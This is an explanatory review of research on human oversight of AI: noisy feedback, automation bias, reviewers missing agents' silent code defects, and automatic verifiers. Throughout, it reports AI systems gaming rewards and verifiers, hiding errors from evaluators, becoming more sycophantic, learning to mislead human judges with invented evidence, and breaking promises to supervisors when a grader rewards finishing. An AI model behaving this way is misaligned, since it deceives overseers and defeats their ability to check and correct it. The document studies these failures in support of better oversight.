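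Yan and colleagues used agent logs to test only the premise that past incidents help predict later ones. They fitted models to coding sessions from five software repositories and tested them on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 incidents. Including the incident history improved predictions by 15.3 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 6.1 to 25.2). Spread over the 52 incidents, this is a roughly one-third higher likelihood per incident. Predictions also improved in a second dataset of 9,017 agent decisions. The researchers call these analyses exploratory and the incident labels provisional.

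Better prediction does not show that one error caused the next, because a hard task could also produce a cluster of unrelated errors. Checking might then prevent fewer later errors than the model assumes. The logs include no test of the effect of checking or of the takeover policy. The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident immediately, and it leaves out emergencies that need an instant stop.

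### Who should analyse first

The order of work can matter even when a person reviews everything. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that safety engineers should finish their own first hazard analysis of a system before they see an AI's. Siddique worries that engineers who see the AI's list first will stop looking elsewhere. Kanarik and colleagues also put the person first, but they did so because engineers knew where to look. A missing hazard may stay hidden until someone gets hurt, whereas a simulator can show that an etching recipe has failed.

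Siddique describes four ways in which seeing the AI's list first can reduce what a reviewer finds, and gives each a multiplier:

- The list narrows the kinds of hazard the reviewer thinks of (0.8).
- Verifying the listed hazards leaves less effort for finding others (0.3).
- Reviewers doubt and discard some hazards that the AI did not list (0.7).
- Managers cut the time available because the AI was so fast (0.6).

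Suppose the engineer alone would find 85% of hazards and the AI alone 65%. If the AI goes first, the expected share is

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68

If the engineer goes first and the AI then looks for gaps, it is

0.85 + 0.15 × (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65) = 0.90

One of the 0.7 values reflects how far the engineer's analysis limits what the AI looks for, and the other is the share of the AI's suggestions that the engineer accepts. Siddique also models two other arrangements. The share found is 88% when a lead engineer combines separate analyses, and 84% when people do all the core analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references.

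All four percentages come from a model with illustrative inputs. Siddique says nobody measured those inputs in safety engineering and calls for experiments to measure them. The comparison is also uneven because the 88% assumes three human analysts, and the same formula gives 84% with one.

The comparison is also uneven, because the 68% for the AI going first includes a 40% cut in the engineer's time but the 90% for the engineer going first does not, although Siddique says that time pressure can affect the engineer's first analysis too. Without the cut, the figures are 70% and 90%. If the same cut reduces the engineer's own share from 85% to 51%, having the engineer go first yields only 67%, slightly less than having the engineer review the AI's list. In the model, therefore, having the engineer go first works better only if the engineer has enough time to do the analysis properly.

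## How do errors in human feedback reach the result?

A reviewer who misses a hazard weakens one safety analysis, but mistakes in the judgements used to train a machine can affect everything it produces afterwards. The harm depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number. Some people pick the worse of two answers by accident. Some consistently favour an irrelevant quality, such as length. Others judge sensibly from what they can see, but can't see something important.

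### How choices become a reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to learn a reward from people's choices. People compare short recordings of an agent's behaviour, in rounds that alternate with training.

To turn the choices into rewards, the training program usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

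P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

where r is the reward. If two answers deserve the same reward, people should choose each of them half the time. A gap of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% preference. The program looks for the rewards that make people's actual choices most likely.

The reward model estimates the gap between two answers' scores from how consistently people choose one over the other. A split of 74 to 26 gives a gap of about 1.05, whether the two answers really are that close or some people clicked the wrong button.

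### Random mistakes

Suppose people would truly choose A over B 90% of the time, but careless clicking flips 20% of the labels. The share of labels that favour A is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A still comes out ahead, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, but each label carries less information. A flip rate of ε multiplies every preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 here. For two nearly equal answers, the supervisor needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels to estimate the true preference as precisely as before. The 90% pair needs about 5.9 times as many, because the flips also make its labels more variable.

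Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related result for methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Their theory treats the model's internal representations of the examples as two clusters of points, with opposite correct choices. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model makes almost no errors on new examples, provided the flip rate stays below

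½ − C · [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of labels, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and C is a constant. With enough labels, the limit approaches 50%. For looser clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²], ignoring logarithmic factors. The 1 − 2ε is the same as in the simple example, so raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% multiplies the requirement by nine.

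Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, on two sets of statements about AI behaviour, with between none and half of the labels flipped. On the set whose clusters lay further apart, accuracy held steady up to a higher flip rate. On the other set, it soon began to fall almost in a straight line. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the clusters better and tolerated more flipped labels, while a smaller model tolerated fewer. The amount of label error that is acceptable may therefore depend on the model.

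Developers may not notice the damage from wrong labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of preferences after flipping up to half of the labels. With 10% flipped, accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved at a flip rate of about 16% in a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% in one with 2 billion.

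A smaller gap does no harm in itself if the search only needs to know which candidate ranks highest. Wu therefore had the reward models choose among as many as 64 answers. The benefit of choosing shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet even then, the reward model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates. (The judge in this test was a reward model trained on the unflipped labels, so it shared any faults in those labels.)

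Wu also found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu sees this as a warning, because people are least certain about close calls. But the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, which is a more severe error than guessing, since people who guess on close calls would get about half of them right.

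In Wu's experiment, 50 online participants chose the better of two AI answers and then had to justify their choice. On four trials each, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. This suggests that asking people to explain their choices is a weak check on those choices. It doesn't measure how often people mislabel answers, because the swap came after the choice, when a real project would already have recorded the answer they picked.

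### Bias that more labels do not remove

Random labeling mistakes can lead a reward model to rely on superficial features. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. The problem is worse when people themselves prefer longer or more confident answers, because the labels then consistently favor such answers.

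Suppose a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one. Judged on quality alone, the correct answer would win 70% of comparisons, a reward gap of 0.85. If length adds 1.5 to the wrong answer's apparent reward, the gap becomes −0.65 and the correct answer wins only 34%. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of that figure from about 5 percentage points to about half a point, which only makes the supervisor more confident in the wrong ranking.

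Real preference data contain biases of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) models how training enlarges a preference for sycophancy, which it defines as agreement with a user's false belief. In the model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(λr), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

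If a language model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, training with λ = 1 raises agreement to 54%. Stronger optimisation, with λ = 3, raises it to 90%. If the language model originally agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise agreement to 2.7% and 17%, respectively. A model that rarely makes the error at first is safer, but strong optimisation can still make the error common.

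If a few answers that agree with the user receive extremely high rewards, strong optimisation can increase sycophancy even when answers that correct the user score better on average. Rare flaws can affect other searches in the same way. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. This method can correct a bias only if the developer has identified it and can detect it in an answer.

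Replacing people with language models may only substitute one bias for another. When Wu explicitly pressured 13 language models to abandon a preference they had just stated, the median model did so about 91% of the time.

### Judging from a partial view

People can apply the right standard and still reward the wrong behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that runs commands on a user's computer and can keep error messages out of the log, which is all the human evaluator sees. If a command fails on 30% of runs and the evaluator approves every log that shows no error message, hiding the errors raises approval from 70% to 100%, although the command still fails just as often.

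If the evaluator instead suspects that a short log hides a failure, training can favour long logs that prove the agent succeeded, even though the evaluator would rather not read them. These theoretical examples are deliberately simple, but they show that evaluators need a realistic idea of what they cannot see, because too much trust or too much suspicion can teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

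*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the robot hand mentioned earlier, which only seemed to grasp a ball, had learned to place itself between the camera and the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Sometimes people never see the behaviour they need to judge. McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated running robot on comparisons generated from a known reward using the Bradley–Terry formula, so no human bias distorted the labels. They then froze the learned reward and used it to train a new robot from scratch. The longer the first robot trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran, but the worse the new robot did.

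McKinney and colleagues suspect that the longer training filled the data with comparisons between good runs, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements of an untrained agent. In a small grid task, averaging five reward models prevented a similar failure, but they caution that this may not work on larger problems.

### Learning to convince evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when people judge models trained on flawed rewards. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether the output came from before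 or after the training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

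Correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on general chatbot preferences, while approval rose by 9.4 points. When the reward was based on similar arguments, evaluators were wrong more often than chance.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed those tests. On the question task, the trained model invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems responsible, rather than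 reinforcement learning in general.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, imitating how evaluators had worked in a pilot study. Both language models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. The study also did not vary the evaluators' skill, so it cannot show how much the problem would have shrunk with better evaluators.

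A model can produce convincing errors without representing who or what is judging it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, in this case a program that scores code. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in one training run without safety training.

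The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one harmless coding style and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The grader gap is

(rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other party prefers it)

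A model that sides with its grader has a positive gap. Højmark and colleagues first tried documents that each described one party's preferences, but models sometimes inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. Giving the parties conflicting preferences reduces that ambiguity.

The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty; in the other set, the roles were reversed. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for its task.

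The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about what the grader rewarded. It broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents that said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when the documents said it rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it trained on any of the documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

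A second honesty test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b whose training by Redwood Research had led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap in one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The grader was automatic, so the experiments do not show that models learn to exploit tired or biased people. But a reward model trained on human choices is also a grader, so a similar tendency could develop in models trained with one.

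### The approval loop

People who supervise AI agents often have to approve one action after another. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, worry that this could start a feedback loop. Tired supervisors approve actions with less scrutiny, and developers train on these approvals as evidence of success. Training then rewards output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which weakens scrutiny further.

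This loop arises only if tired supervisors accept some kinds of output more readily than others. If they approved everything, their approvals would carry less information but would not favour any kind of output.

Suppose alert supervisors approve 90% of sound, detailed plans and 60% of flawed plans that are easy to skim. Tired supervisors lose patience with the detailed plans and approve only 70% of them, but they approve 95% of the flawed ones. If supervisors are tired for more than about 55% of their reviews, the flawed plans get the higher approval rate, and training will favour them.

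Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not test it. They cite research on automation and reports from users of AI agents to support the claim that repeated approvals make people less attentive. The next step, using approvals in training, is partly established practice, since developers commonly train language models on human feedback. It is less clear how much of that feedback consists of hurried approvals of agents' actions.

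The closest real case involves chatbot users rather than people supervising agents. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributes regressions in behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

Wen and colleagues measured how training on a flawed reward can make a model's wrong output more convincing. Their programming evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, even though they worked slightly harder. But the evaluators were short of time, not worn out by repeated approvals, and the last step, in which easier output makes people check less carefully, is still conjecture. None of these experiments followed supervisors through repeated rounds of approval and retraining, so they cannot show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear.

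Mitchell and colleagues want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of how well people check, though they do not reject training on preferences.

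## How often do people catch the machine's errors?

Measuring how well people catch a machine's errors requires two rates. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer catches 30 errors and misses 20. They also flag 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so only 30 of their 125 flags are right.

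A better machine might get only 10 of 1,000 outputs wrong. With the same reviewer, four errors get through instead of 20, but only six of the 105 outputs the reviewer flags are actually wrong. If each output takes two minutes to check, the reviewer finds an error about every 67 minutes with the first machine and about every five and a half hours with the better one. It is harder to keep checking carefully when errors turn up so rarely.

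The reviewer's detection rate would probably fall as well, because people miss a larger share of things that are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. They also raised fewer false alarms. The students knew the proportion in advance. Requiring stronger evidence for something rare is sensible if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but in medicine a missed cancer is usually worse.

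Majority voting doesn't help once the average reviewer misses more than half. If three reviewers each independently catch 48.9% of the cancerous cells, a majority vote catches 48.4%. The miss rate in the experiment also rose as the vote grew from one student to seven. Flagging an image if at least one of the three reviewers flags it would catch about 87%, but would also produce more false alarms.

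### Defects that passed the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often 36 people overseeing a coding agent caught its errors. Each participant used the agent for six short Python tasks and had to run automatic checks before handing the work over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the checks in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

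Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied greatly between tasks, but participants' average confidence that they had met all the requirements barely changed.

| Task | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
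| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Of the 43 times participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 on 34.

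Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often conflate. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. Participants showed behavioural oversight in 65 of the 71 cases, doing something beyond the compulsory checks.

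In 28 of those 65 cases, however, the extra checks produced no evidence of the defect. In the Billing task, for example, a program that ignores refunds gives the right total for every member who has none, so rerunning the supplied example doesn't reveal the defect. Testing a cancelled charge doesn't reveal it either. To find it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the total was not zero.

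In about two thirds of the 43 misses, the participant had not tested any particular requirement. In six of these cases the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone, and in 23 the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five other cases the participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five the test exposed the defect but the participant misread the result, and in the remaining four the participant recognised the problem but did not fix it.

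Better programmers fixed more silent defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The share fixed also rose from 28% to 51% after people saw their results for the first three tasks. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks produced evidence of the defect.

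Visible failures seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Successful attempts also took longer (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but some of that time must have been spent fixing the code.

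### Making the agent's work easier to review

An agent that carries out a long task usually leaves a trace, a record of its steps and the reasons for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how to present this record. The agent was Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology firm.

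In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the standard display, which lists every action alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. The agent's most common error, which it made six times, was to estimate the youth price when it could not find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the display long and repetitive, and several looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd.

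The second study tested three shorter summaries that the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so differences between tasks could explain much of the variation in these rates.

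Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a web page at one step, and a summary of the plan leaves that step out.

In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

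| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The number of sound answers they wrongly rejected fell from two to none, which accounts for the small rise in accuracy. With so few judgements, the effect on accuracy could be anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. The clearest change was the extra confidence in wrong answers, but the confidence interval for that change only just excludes zero.

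A likely reason is that the researchers prepared the new display only from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that those ticks made people more confident. Participants could navigate the agent's account more quickly, but they still had to work out for themselves whether it was true.

### How developers review agents at work

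People at work can choose how much to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent began. They set limits on what it could do, drafted plans with it and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the results, and to keep up with the volume of code they relied on four shortcuts:

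- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Trusting passing tests let many silent defects through in the laboratory. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area is also risky, because a developer is least able to spot errors there. One developer who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, had read every line and said the lines "looked legit".

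Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. The developers also put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, which are easier to review than long ones.

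In a survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Almost all respondents (99.1%) had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. That figure includes anyone who had done so even once, so it is little guide to how often this happens. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found a moderate shift towards verification work. Some developers described spending more time on checking, while others described growing less cautious.

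### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Part of its effect is easy to isolate in people who were right before they saw the recommendation.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

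Physicians were also more willing to accept good advice when it had apparent support. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time with apparent support and 34% without. The sources weren't assigned at random, and wrong answers with convincing sources may have come from harder questions, so the difference doesn't measure exactly the effect of adding a citation.

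Estimates of automation bias depend heavily on which decisions researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave up a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right or the expert had already made a mistake. Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where wrong advice could have misled them, or 35%. Those 17 cases were about 2% of all 736 decisions the physicians made. In the tissue study, time pressure did not change how often the bias occurred, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

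Experience helps people catch the machine's errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

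Warning people about a machine's errors may not be enough to help them catch those errors. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of dark and light cells, and a simulated aid gave wrong advice on one type of image. People who used the aid misclassified 35% of those images without a warning and 32% with one, compared with 4% for people who worked without the aid. Lower trust doesn't guarantee that people will reject wrong advice either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

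### Fatigue and loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that repeated approvals can cause. This happens partly because checking can add to the work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured mental workload while programmers tried to understand pieces of code. AI assistance increased workload for code of every size, by about the same amount whether or not the programmers knew the language well. They still had to understand the code, but they also had to manage the assistant and compare its explanations with their own understanding.

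*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study that links exhaustion with using too many AI tools that need oversight. Workload and exhaustion are plausible causes of missed errors, but neither study reports a detection rate. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, detection rose in the second half of the session, but the session consisted of six short tasks with feedback halfway through, so it is a poor test of what happens over a working week.

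Loss of skill would do more lasting damage, since reviewers need skill to recognise errors. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. She called this an "irony of automation".

The medical evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into use. A more recent Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI system that points out possible polyps. The table shows how often they found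 at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

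### From planted errors to daily work

At work, nobody can count the errors that everyone missed, so many experiments plant errors to measure how often people detect them. The resulting rate depends on which errors the researchers chose. If Dissanayake and colleagues had replaced the Conflicts defect with one as easy to find as the Billing defect, their overall detection rate would have been about 51% instead of 39%.

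Planted errors are also unusually common. Two thirds of the agent's programs in that study were faulty, as were half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final experiment. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, these studies may overstate how well reviewers catch them when a machine is usually right. Other differences may lead the studies to understate it. One participant in the programming study said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort, and developers at work often know the project and may have colleagues who check the code again.

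The experiments therefore show how checking fails more reliably than how often it fails. People stay confident after an uninformative test, and this finding doesn't depend much on the exact mix of errors. The developers also describe relying on tests, which makes it more believable that the finding holds outside the laboratory.

Organisations can measure how often people catch errors by mixing items with known answers into their daily work. About 90 known errors would be enough to estimate a 60% detection rate to within 10 percentage points. Epping and colleagues studied DiagnosUs, a platform that already does this, where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In their field experiment with 290 participants, a third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells.

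When 20% of the known images were cancerous, the same share as in the other images, individual participants missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half of the known images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Planting extra errors therefore changes the behaviour an organisation is trying to measure, although the organisation may welcome the change if misses do serious harm.

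The known images can also correct a bias after the fact. Some participants gave the probability p that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. The researchers then converted each probability into a corrected one, f, using

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α · ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers, first for each participant and then for the average of nine participants. If α and β were both 1, a 35% probability would become 59%, and the cell would count as cancerous. When 20% of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells, majority votes among nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The corrected averages missed about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of around 3%. The correction requires known cases that resemble the new ones, and such cases are easier to get for blood cells than for new software.

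## What changes when results can be checked automatically?

People tire of checking, and they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A verifier, a program that scores or accepts candidate solutions automatically, has neither weakness. But it applies its test exactly as written, so a mistake in the test affects every candidate.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a search system that depends on verifiers. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. Most of these ask for an object with some extreme property, such as the tightest packing of 11 cubes inside a larger one. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and a verifier. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the verifier runs and scores the new versions, and the best go into the next round.

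Most of these programs search for the object rather than construct it directly. Each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

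### Exploited verifiers

With that many candidates, even a rare flaw in a verifier is likely to give some candidate an undeserved top score. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon" and describe several cases.

One problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain with a given share of all possible connections. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve made up of arches. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against connections. The verifier joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve tried to minimise.

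A network with half of all possible connections can have no triangles, but one with two thirds must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Between these two points, the true minimum follows an arch, so a straight line drawn between them is too low. At 60% of connections, the line gives 13.3%, while the true minimum is about 14.2%. The search placed its points so that the lines between them cut off as much of the arches as possible, which gave it a better score than the correct answer.

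The researchers repaired the verifier by replacing the straight lines with limits they could prove. Adding connections never lowers the minimum share of triangles and raises it by at most three times the share of connections added, so each network sets an upper limit at every other density. With only the two networks above, the limit at a density of 60% is 22.2%. That is too high, but the search can lower it only by finding a better network. With this score, the search converged on the correct curve.

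The researchers noticed the fault because the score beat a known optimum. An open problem might have given them no such warning.

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted went wrong in a similar way. Its score depended on integrals, which the verifier estimated numerically, and the search always ended up with a highly irregular function whose integrals the verifier got badly wrong. They suggest allowing only step functions with fixed step widths, which worked on related problems, but they did not rerun this one. They took precautions on another problem, which was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders so that each touches all the others. The search could have exploited rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel, so the verifier required every contact to lie within a cube 100 units wide.

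Language models made the scoring even easier to exploit. In one game, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to question a cheap language model that had been given the function. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but some questions led it to quote the function anyway, and the best programs got it to do so as quickly as possible. The researchers then restricted the answers to yes or no, which stopped the leak, but the model still often answered wrongly.

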